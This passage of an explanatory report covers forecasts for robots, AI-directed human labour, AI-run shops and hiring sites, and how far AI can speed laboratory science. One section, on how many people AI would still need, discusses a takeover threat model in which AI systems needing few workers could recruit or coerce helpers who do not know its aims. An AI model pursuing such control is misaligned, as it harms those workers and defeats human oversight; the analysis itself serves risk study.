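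Lee's case is harder to judge. His literal condition for changing his mind, a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, has begun to be met. But he was imagining cheap, reliable robots that do useful work, and most of this year's robots aren't doing ordinary paid jobs. He could reasonably wait to see whether factories and warehouses order more once the trials end. He also said that fast progress with few humanoids in use would suggest people remain essential, because employers would be pairing specialised machines with workers who do the last 1 to 5 percent of the job.

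The last row of the table matters most for self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and wants someone to map which steps they do and track their number. The robot results since June provide little evidence about that number, since they come from simulators and laboratories rather than mines or power plants.

### How accurate past forecasts were

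A Rethink Priorities blog post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), compared the survey's 32 tasks with what AI could do by February 2023. By its count, AI had done ten of them, and the researchers had expected about nine. It also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of:

(probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not

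The researchers scored 0.21, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, so they did only slightly better than someone who always says 50 percent. They were right about the overall pace but often wrong about which tasks would come first. Text and coding came sooner than they expected, and robotics and games came later.

The evidence on robotics was thin at the time because only laundry, of the three physical tasks, had reached its median forecast date, and only just. It is stronger now that the date for LEGO has also passed. Laundry has taken at least 1.9 times as long as the 2016 researchers expected, while publishable theorems took AI at most about a quarter of the time they expected. The errors went in opposite directions, but there are too few tasks to use these ratios to correct other forecasts.

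Forecasts about driverless vehicles have a mixed record. Waymo's slow progress beyond 99 percent shows how badly people can misjudge the time the final improvements take. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious and expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by about 2027, which could still prove roughly right.

In a newer forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024, while the public expects 12 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The experts' figure requires a 74-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about once a year. Waymo's plan to double its fleet every six months until the end of 2027 would more than meet that pace. But its rides in California grew by only 50 percent in the past year, and six years of growth at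 that rate would bring the national share to 3 percent. The forecast therefore depends on rapid growth in new cities.

The panel has been too cautious about mathematics. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040 at 60 percent. This happened a year after the report came out. One event that was given a 20 percent chance doesn't prove bad judgement, but the panel's forecasts for software were also too slow. In spring 2026, its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

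### Which forecasts from before September 2026 still hold

Forecasts of the controller date have been the least accurate. GPT-6 Astra disproved the assumption that language models could only plan and that every movement would need a specialised model trained on robot data. Goldberg's 2025 forecast that robot surgeons and butlers were more than ten years away rested partly on the shortage of such data. GPT-6 Astra weakens that part of his argument, but not his doubts about reliability.

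The change is hard to quantify. The Metaculus date for a general AI system with a robot moved 42 months earlier between October 2025 and late 2026, but 35 months of that shift had occurred by the mid-to-late-2026 reading, which may predate Astra. Forecasters had apparently begun to expect faster progress before they saw it. Levine's median forecast of 2030 for robots that run a household looked bold in 2025. It is now close to the crowd's date for the model car test, although running a household is much harder.

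Forecasts about robot bodies and fleets have changed much less. Better software doesn't cool an overheated motor or make a robot's finger last longer, so Brooks's prediction that dexterous hands won't be generally available before 2030 is about as plausible as it was in January. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to build a large fleet starts from a finished prototype, so September's results affect that forecast only if they lead to an earlier prototype.

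The gap may have changed less than the expected date of either AGI or robot control. If both arrive three years earlier than people thought, the time between them stays the same. Someone who updates an old robot forecast because of Astra should also update the AGI forecast because of the Riemann proof.

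## How AI acts on the physical world through people

AI will affect the physical world before human-level robots exist, however long they take to arrive. An AI system that can send messages and spend money can order parts from a machine shop, book a courier or hire an electrician. It can also run equipment that takes commands from a computer, such as the valves in a chemical plant. Anthropic's proposed standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory and factory devices would let AI run more of this equipment. But these machines usually need people to tend them. A computer-controlled milling machine cuts metal by itself, but in most workshops someone has to clamp the metal in place, clear away the waste and change worn cutters.

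How much AGI could raise physical output before good robots arrive therefore depends largely on how much more people could do with its help.

### AI-directed human labour

Forethought expects the first large gains in physical production to come from AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work by following an AI system's instructions. Workers would carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, so the AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large projects by changing people's tasks as the work went on. Cotra and Lee discuss a more extreme version, in which people wear cameras and are told exactly what to do through earpieces.

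An untrained person could repair a broken boiler by pointing a camera at it and following an AI's instructions. The AI would find the fault, order the part and say which screw to loosen, while the person supplied the hands and sense of touch that robots lack. This could start before robots improve, because the AI would need only cognitive skills. Forethought thinks companies could introduce this kind of help quite quickly in principle, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

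Its rough estimate is that physical output could rise about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

The three numbers multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down while stressing its uncertainty.

The figure for better workers comes partly from studies of people within the same firm, where the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Doubling output would mean raising everyone to the top of that range. Some of the best workers' advantage is knowledge, such as which job to do first or what is causing a strange noise, and an AI could pass that on. Strength, stamina and manual skill are harder to pass on through an earpiece. If the best workers produce 1.75 times the average and AI closes half the gap, output per worker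 rises by about 40 percent. The gain could be larger if AI redesigned the work itself, or if counting items misses much of what makes a worker good. For example, a plumber whose joints never leak may be worth far more than another who fits the same number of pipes.

The threefold gain from better organisation overlaps with this, because well-run firms also tend to attract better workers. If better staff account for a factor of 1.5, only a factor of two remains for everything else. Part of that may come from newer machines, which advice can't supply, or from a brand that lets the firm charge more, which not every firm can have at once.

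Doubling the number of manual workers is plausible in theory. About 63 percent of US jobs need someone on site, so moving everyone else into physical work would multiply the on-site workforce by 1.6. McKinsey estimates that physical work takes up a third of working hours, which means it could triple if all other workers switched to it. Not everyone could switch, because some office workers are not fit enough for building work or live too far from sites that need people.

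Even if all three gains were real, they wouldn't fully multiply, because the extra workers would have to share the existing tools and machines. A common rule of thumb in economics is that doubling labour without adding equipment raises output by about half, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.6:

increase in output = gain from organisation × (gain in skill × increase in workers)^0.6

Forethought's factors then give 3 × (2 × 2)^0.6, or about 7. The more cautious figures above give 2 × (1.4 × 2)^0.6, or about 3.7.

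The increase would also vary between industries. Many steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so a more skilled crew can't get much more out of the same equipment. Repair and construction have more room to improve, because workers spend so much of their time finding faults, waiting for other trades and redoing bad work. Poorer countries could gain more than the United States if their average firm is further behind the best ones. For the United States, a tenfold rise looks too high unless AI also adds a lot of equipment, but even a threefold rise would be enormous.

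### Evidence from workplaces and laboratories

Researchers have seldom measured how much AI guidance helps with manual work. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a paper on how AI could help scientists with physical tasks, notes that studies of AI assistance typically involve desk work. It cites one exception, a study of assistants that help factory workers fix mechanical problems on production lines.

The best-known result from a real workplace comes from customer support. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that AI suggestions raised support agents' productivity by 15 percent on average and by up to 30 percent for the less experienced, who began to work more like the top performers. So AI can spread good workers' habits, but the average gain was far less than a doubling. Advice may also be easier to use in an office, where a support agent can send a suggested sentence as it stands,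 than on a building site, where a bricklayer still has to lay the bricks.

AI assistance can also hurt workers' performance. In a telemarketing experiment covered by the same review, an AI system screened out uninterested customers, and less skilled sellers then took longer because the remaining calls were harder. Something similar could happen on a building site if machines took over the easy jobs and left beginners with the harder ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, notes that workers may perform worse when they use AI for tasks beyond its abilities.

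The most encouraging evidence on manual work comes from a Harvard cleanroom where researchers make tiny devices on silicon wafers. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a system that guides people using instructions shown in goggles. The goggles film what the wearer does and track their hands and eyes. Language models compare this with the written procedure and recordings of experts, then display the next step or a warning. For example, when someone set an etching machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds, the system displayed the correct settings, 50 watts for 30 seconds. It caught four types of mistake with an average accuracy of 96 percent.

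Beginners who had only the manual often missed steps or did them in the wrong order. Beginners using APEX completed the etching procedure as productively as a typical experienced user. They also coated a wafer to the right thickness at the first attempt, which the unaided beginners couldn't do. These were demonstrations rather than a randomised trial, and some of the researchers work for a company, UltraReality Technology. Another group of beginners working with a human instructor would have made the comparison more informative, since few people learn to use such machines from the manual alone.

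A much larger trial found less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could use language models. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI had completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent) and generally got further through each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6.

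Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish, compared with 12 percent of the others. They had some reason for optimism, since OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). But a beginner may not know which question to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to see someone do the task.

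APEX addressed several of these problems. It monitored the work continuously, so people didn't have to describe what had gone wrong, and it drew on experts' recordings of the same procedure. Its tasks were also easier, each a short procedure on a known machine. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable, so a repeat would probably show more benefit. The repeat would be most useful if it used goggles.

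An AI guiding a worker can still have trouble seeing what the worker's hands are doing. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of smart-glasses research, describes a test in which 16 people followed step-by-step guidance for tasks like making coffee and setting up a games console. The system sometimes missed what their hands had done, which caused errors and made people confirm the same step again. Another assistant in the survey reduced frustration but didn't save a significant amount of time.

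Some employers are already trying out AI without waiting for better evidence. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reported in February that the chain was testing AI headsets in 500 US restaurants. The headsets can recite recipes, warn managers when stock is low and track how friendly employees are to customers.

### AI as a manager and employer

An AI system can also run a business and leave the physical work to its staff. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because Claude sold some items for less than they had cost. The problem was business judgement, which is cognitive work, so an AGI should do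 better. In January 2026, Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence still listed managing a profitable vending machine among the things Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do.

Andon Labs has since put AI in charge of a boutique in San Francisco and a café. The café lost money under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the company published a post on why. Many cafés run by people also lose money, so one loss is weak evidence about AI managers in general.

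AI agents can also hire strangers through the software interface of RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and advertises over 787,000 profiles of people looking for work. A customer might ask someone to inspect a shopfront or collect a package. After the worker sends proof, such as a photograph, the site releases the payment.

Far more people want this work than there is work to do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) counted 303 listings in February that had attracted 50,953 applications. The median listing had 29 applicants and paid $25 per worker. In May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings, all but one on this site, and 531 of them had already been cancelled. Two competing sites were almost empty.

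Most of the customers seem to be people. Of the 779 listings in May that advertised an actual task, 676 were labeled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. The labels may undercount AI, because in February nearly every listing was labeled "human", including all 99 that came in through software channels, though people can use those channels too. In May, 48.5 percent of the tasks involved doing something in the physical world.

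An AI agent with a budget can already book a courier or plumber from an ordinary business, which has trained staff and insurance. The low number of AI customers on this website therefore doesn't mean that agents would struggle to find help. A website like this one is more useful for odd jobs that no business offers.

Customers who can't visit have trouble checking the work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 percent of tasks required a photograph, 31 percent required proof of the worker's identity, and 19 percent involved repeated work, availability or checks. Collecting that evidence takes time and can require workers to give up some privacy, but the advertised price doesn't show how much time or privacy is involved.

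### Speed, consent and the law

People take in spoken instructions slowly. At 150 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, a ten-word instruction takes four seconds. An AI speaking through an earpiece can tell a worker which cable to connect but can't guide each finger while they do it. Goggles can show a position faster than words can describe it, but the worker still has to make the movement. People also need sleep, and training them faster doesn't make them stronger. Forethought expects these limits to lead companies to adopt robots once AI-directed workers have raised output by a moderate factor.

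Workers may also refuse. Lee thinks an AI system could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He doubts people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. Many delivery drivers already follow routes and deadlines set by software, so some people will accept a lot of direction if they are paid enough. Constant filming is a bigger demand, especially if the employer also uses the footage to score workers' friendliness.

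Labour law could also slow this down. Employers remain responsible for safety and working hours even if an AI plans the shifts. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker on a digital labour platform. Rules like this allow AI to direct the work but require a person to make some management decisions.

Liability is less clear when the customer is an AI agent on a website. An AI system can't own property or be a defendant in court, so anyone injured because of its instructions has to sue a person or a company. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman have no reliable way to tell whether a human, an AI agent or an automated program is hiring them. Someone who gets hurt may therefore not know whom to sue. Businesses will probably need insurance before they use AI-directed workers for dangerous jobs,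 and an insurer would want to know how often the AI gives bad instructions.

### Knowledge that no one has written down

An AI system can't pass on knowledge it lacks, and much practical skill is tacit, meaning that people use it without ever having written it down. Lee's example of a chip industry that loses all its workers depends on this kind of knowledge. He also suspects that chipmakers have already automated most of the routine work. If so, the remaining staff mainly handle breakdowns and other surprises, which are the hardest part of the work to learn from a manual.

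Cotra replied that companies would pay to train AI on this work, and that a capable AI could relearn it by trial and error. The first reply is stronger because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the largest manufacturer, can easily supply, and plans to build factories in the United States keep running into a shortage of people with the right training.

The work in the Harvard cleanroom offers some support for both replies, since chip factories also coat and etch silicon wafers. Lin and colleagues captured part of the experts' tacit knowledge by recording their actions and matching them to each step of the procedure. APEX also helped researchers find the right settings for a coating after two measurements instead of 12. When a soft layer was difficult to move onto a wafer, APEX suggested a different method, which worked. But a university laboratory can spoil a few wafers without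 much harm, while a chip factory puts each wafer through hundreds of steps over several months, so a mistake may not show up until much later.

Other companies are recording skilled trades. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a lab that does the repairs for free so that it can film them with wearable sensors and use the footage to train robots. Such videos don't capture what the plumber feels or why an expert decided to leave something alone. Experts may also be unwilling to help train robots that could replace them.

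Lee's thought experiment, in which the experts vanish overnight, is harsher than what AI is likely to face. In practice, experts would probably be around for years to answer questions and correct mistakes. AI-directed labour would speed up the transfer of their knowledge, because every supervised repair would add another recording. Cotra's position therefore seems stronger than Lee's, unless the experts disappear suddenly.

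### How many people AI would still need

The extreme case of AI doing without people is self-sufficient AI. Planned Obsolescence counts AI as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first the AI systems might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to replace everything that wore out and find new materials when the old ones became scarce.

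By this definition, an AI that could run power stations through robots would still depend on people if people were actually running them when humanity died out. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition because forecasters then have to say how quickly they expect companies to adopt AI. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

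Cotra also suggests weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI population would still need and how skilled those people would have to be. In one, a thousand unskilled people could sustain the AI population by following instructions through earpieces, while millions of robots did the rest of the physical work. Lee agrees that some version of this would arrive long before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take far more people. He first says tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

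Lee's main reason is geography. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and deal with problems in mines and forests. Even if robots do 99 percent of a job, a person has to be nearby for the rest, and someone at a mine in Chile can't help at a factory in Taiwan. He adds that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand human-like bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

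Keeping one person on duty at a site at all times takes about 4.2 full-time workers, because a week has 168 hours and each worker covers 40. A million sites would need 4.2 million people, or 420,000 if each person on duty could cover ten sites.

An AI population might need fewer sites than Lee estimates. His figure is for a modern civilisation with all its products, but AI systems don't need most consumer goods, just as Binder's self-expanding industries don't need waiters. They could also stockpile spare parts and build their factories close together. But it is hard to say where the list of necessary industries ends, since chip factories need chemicals, chemical plants need pumps and pumps need steel, which is also why Cotra can only guess at the number for today's AI.

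The expertise of the workers AI depends on matters as much as their number. If only a few thousand engineers know how to run a chip factory, they could stop production by walking out. An AI that had learned their tacit knowledge could direct other people to do the work instead. AI could therefore become less dependent on any particular group of workers while still needing just as many people in total.

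Cotra cares about these numbers because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. An AI that needed tens of millions of people couldn't kill everyone without destroying itself. If it needed only hundreds or thousands, it might find that many willing helpers or force people to work for it. Planned Obsolescence calls it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. People can do such work without agreeing to its purpose. Most employees of large organisations have little say in their employer's aims, and workers on RentAHuman may not even know what kind of customer they are serving. To stop an AI by refusing to work, people would have to realise what it was doing and act together, and some would have to give up their pay.

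## Scientific progress when experiments still need hands

Laboratory science is another kind of work that AI can direct but can't yet do alone. How much this slows research depends on the field. A mathematician needs no physical experiments, while a doctor testing a cancer drug may have to wait years to find out whether patients live longer.

### From proofs to particle accelerators

Mathematics depends least on physical trials. Alpöge and Claude needed only computers to find and check their proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a wider version of it. Their first proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and a version more than 200 times shorter was available within five days. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed the shorter version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

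Theoretical computer science is much the same. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the kinds of problem on which quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Other parts of computer science need experiments, such as training an AI model to see how well a new method works. Those experiments require time and expensive chips, but no manual work.

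The next fields are those where other people have already taken the measurements. In September, Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins in less than a day and found an enzyme system that no one had described in print. Even in these fields, some obstacles are practical rather than intellectual. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* points out that AI agents often lack a dependable way to query biological databases, and that taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome can invalidate an analysis.

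In laboratory biology and chemistry, AI can plan an experiment and interpret the results, but a person or machine still has to carry it out. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude successfully designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target as many drugs do, for 14 of 15 targets. Such designs used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. In one version of the test, the models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running the whole time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A laboratory then had to make the proteins and measure whether they attached.

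Clinical medicine is slower because researchers have to observe people's health over months or years, and are limited in what they can try. Some physics is slower still. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first sent a beam around it in 2008. AI might analyse a year of its data in a day, but it can't analyse collisions until a machine has produced them. Astronomers also depend on large instruments, though their archives hold plenty of data for AI to analyse while they wait for the next telescope.

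### How much faster thinking can help

As with robot development, faster thinking shortens only part of a research project. If physical steps take up a share *s* of the time, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

However much AI speeds up the thinking in a project, the whole project can't speed up by more than a factor of 1 ÷ *s*, where *s* is the share of its original time spent on physical work. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If 60 percent of a project's time is physical, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 1.67 times as fast, so five years of work would still take three.

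| Physical share of the time | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 90% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |

These shares are illustrative, because no one has good measurements of *s* for whole fields. Waiting for cells to grow counts as physical time even if nobody is in the room. The formula assumes that thinking and physical steps happen one after the other. A biologist who plans the next experiment while the current one runs may gain nothing from planning faster.

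### Ways around the limit

The formula assumes that AI would run the same experiments in the same order as people. An AI that chose better experiments would need fewer. If it reached the same answer with half as many, a project that now spends 60 percent of its time on physical work could go 3.3 times as fast, rather than 1.67 times.

The best measurement of this skill comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

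If an AI were 2.3 times as efficient with laboratory experiments, the maximum speed-up for the same project would rise to about 3.8 times. But experiments on a computer are easier to repeat exactly than experiments on cells, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about AI research. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says that a question like which experiment would be best has no right answer. In Briefly's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks show how AI can accelerate scientific discovery*, she describes such problems as hard both to solve and to check. Developers therefore can't train a model on them as easily as on proofs.

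Between 22 and 35 percent of Claude's protein designs attached to their targets, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project. At a success rate of 12.5 percent, the middle of the typical range, a laboratory has to test 23 designs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. At 28.5 percent, the middle of Claude's range, it has to test nine. This calculation treats each design as an independent attempt, which is too simple because some targets are much harder than others. For one protein, RBX1, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives a success rate of 40 percent for Claude and 3.7 percent for people in an earlier competition.

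Simulation can replace some experiments. Finding the shape of a protein used to take months or years of laboratory work, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now often predict it within minutes. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had worked out experimentally over about 50 years. No comparable collection shows how whole cells or patients respond to new drugs, so someone would have to measure those responses before a model could learn to predict them.

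Laboratories can also run many experiments at once, which helps most when the experiments don't depend on each other. If each has to build on the last, ten laboratories can't finish the series ten times sooner. Running experiments in parallel needs more equipment and more people to operate it, and the time saved can be modest, as it was when Xiao and colleagues used eight robots instead of one.

### Amodei's compressed century

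The best-known forecast of how far AI could speed up biology comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who trained as a biologist. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, asks how much extra intelligence helps when the other inputs to research stay the same. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control equipment and give people instructions. In his view, five things would limit what it could do:

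- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** No one can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, ethics and habits all restrict what researchers can do.
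- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. He thinks AI would get around many of them over time, perhaps by inventing cell tests that replace animal tests.

He guesses that there is about one major discovery a year in biology, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, and that together these discoveries produce more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. That would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, enough to eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and some have to be repeated.

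By the formula above, faster thinking alone could produce a tenfold gain only if physical steps took up no more than 10 percent of research time. Amodei doesn't claim they take so little. He expects most of the gain to come from better ideas, many tested in parallel. He gives three reasons for thinking biology is short of ideas: the same few people often make several of the big discoveries, many discoveries could have come years earlier, and successful projects are often small and poorly funded.

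The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. A scientist who has made one major discovery attracts money and talented students, so a second discovery may come partly from having more people to do the work. The second reason depends heavily on the example of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Amodei says that people knew of it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

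Only some of that delay was a failure of insight. Japanese researchers described the odd DNA repeats in 1987. In 2005, three groups noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched viral DNA, which was possible only because other scientists had by then sequenced enough of it. An experiment in 2007 showed that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and another in 2012 showed that researchers could reprogram the system to cut DNA of their choice. A brilliant AI in 1990 would have lacked the data to find the match, but one in 2005 might have gone straight to gene editing and saved several years.

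The history of drug development is a stronger objection to Amodei's forecast. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, reading DNA and screening chemicals became much cheaper. Since these savings didn't make drugs cheaper to develop, using AI to lower the cost of thinking might not do so either.

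One possible explanation is that laboratory tests are poor at predicting which drugs will work in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used a model to calculate that raising the correlation between a test's results and a drug's real usefulness by only 0.1 can be worth as much as screening ten times as many chemicals. This partly supports Amodei's case, since he expects AI to invent better tests as well as use existing ones faster. But to confirm that a new test predicts human results, researchers must compare it with human results, which are slow to collect.

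Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They argue that scientists publish far more papers than they used to but aren't making progress much faster, so the main problem isn't a shortage of papers. AI might make things worse by producing more work than anyone can check or understand. That seems a serious risk if AI is used to write more papers of the usual kind, but it applies less to an AI that could also check the work, which is the kind Amodei has in mind.

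Until there are capable robots, people have to do the experiments, and this is the objection most specific to that period. Testing ten times as many ideas takes roughly ten times as much laboratory work, unless AI chooses experiments much better than people do. Amodei suggests that AI could direct people as a senior scientist directs graduate students. That should work with trained staff, but there aren't ten times as many of them. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than beginners without it. Amodei's forecast therefore depends either on better ways to train and guide people or on laboratories that need far fewer of them.

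### What automated laboratories have done

A-Lab, the first autonomous laboratory to attract wide attention, also provoked a dispute. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that their lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the results with X-rays, while software chose the recipes and identified what had formed. People kept the laboratory supplied, and the system couldn't regrind a sample between heatings, which chemists do routinely.

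*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. By its analysis, about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known in disordered versions, in which different atoms share the same positions in the crystal at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had carried out the experiments well enough. The dispute was about interpreting the results, which is cognitive work that today's models would probably do better.

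OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and had it look for cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. The reaction mixes the contents of broken-up cells with salts, sugars and other ingredients, so there are many possible recipes. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system cut the cost per gram by 40 percent from the best previous result and produced 27 percent more protein per litre. Machine Herald's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks Build an Autonomous Lab* (2026) says the cost fell from $698 to $422 a gram.

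The system tested over 36,000 recipes on 580 plates in six rounds, according to AiNews' *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%*. If each reaction took four hours, running them one after another would have taken more than 16 years. The project took six months because each round tested about 6,000 recipes together. But a round took a month on average, far longer than the reactions, so preparing and organising the work faster could probably have saved a lot more time.

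People still carried bottles of chemicals and loaded the plates, as gu-log's *GPT-5 Becomes a Lab Scientist* (2026) points out. The results also cover only one protein. The task suited automation because every experiment used the same small wells and the same measurement, and only the recipe changed. Someone studying how a tumour spreads in mice would need many different procedures, some of them surgical.

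In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred hypotheses at once, rather than to greater intelligence. Kelly says that 95 percent of the cost of ordinary research is overhead, such as staff, space and equipment. He wants 90 percent to go on chemicals instead, which would produce ten times as much data per dollar. Kelly sells automated laboratories, so he has reason to emphasise them over the model. No one seems to have published a comparison with human scientists using the same laboratory for the same six months, which would show how much GPT-5 contributed.

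Newer results show more progress in planning experiments than in doing them. In August, according to eWeek, Claude Opus 5 interpreted raw files from two kinds of chemistry instrument in 23 and 19 minutes, but a contract laboratory had prepared and measured the samples. Anthropic has run its own biology laboratory since the spring, where human scientists do all the physical work. Amodei has said that Claude may one day run the equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

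### An enzyme system found within a day

The first discovery from Anthropic's laboratory shows how quickly AI can search existing data and how much slower the next steps are. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* describes how Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Conventional programs sort DNA sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss oddities no one thought to look for. A biologist might notice them but can't read billions of sequences.

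*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human help after the initial brief. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. The agents filed 19 reports for people to read. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

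Anthropic calls the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeated stretch of DNA. People compare ART to CRISPR because both have a row of repeats, but ART has none of the genes found near the repeats in CRISPR systems.

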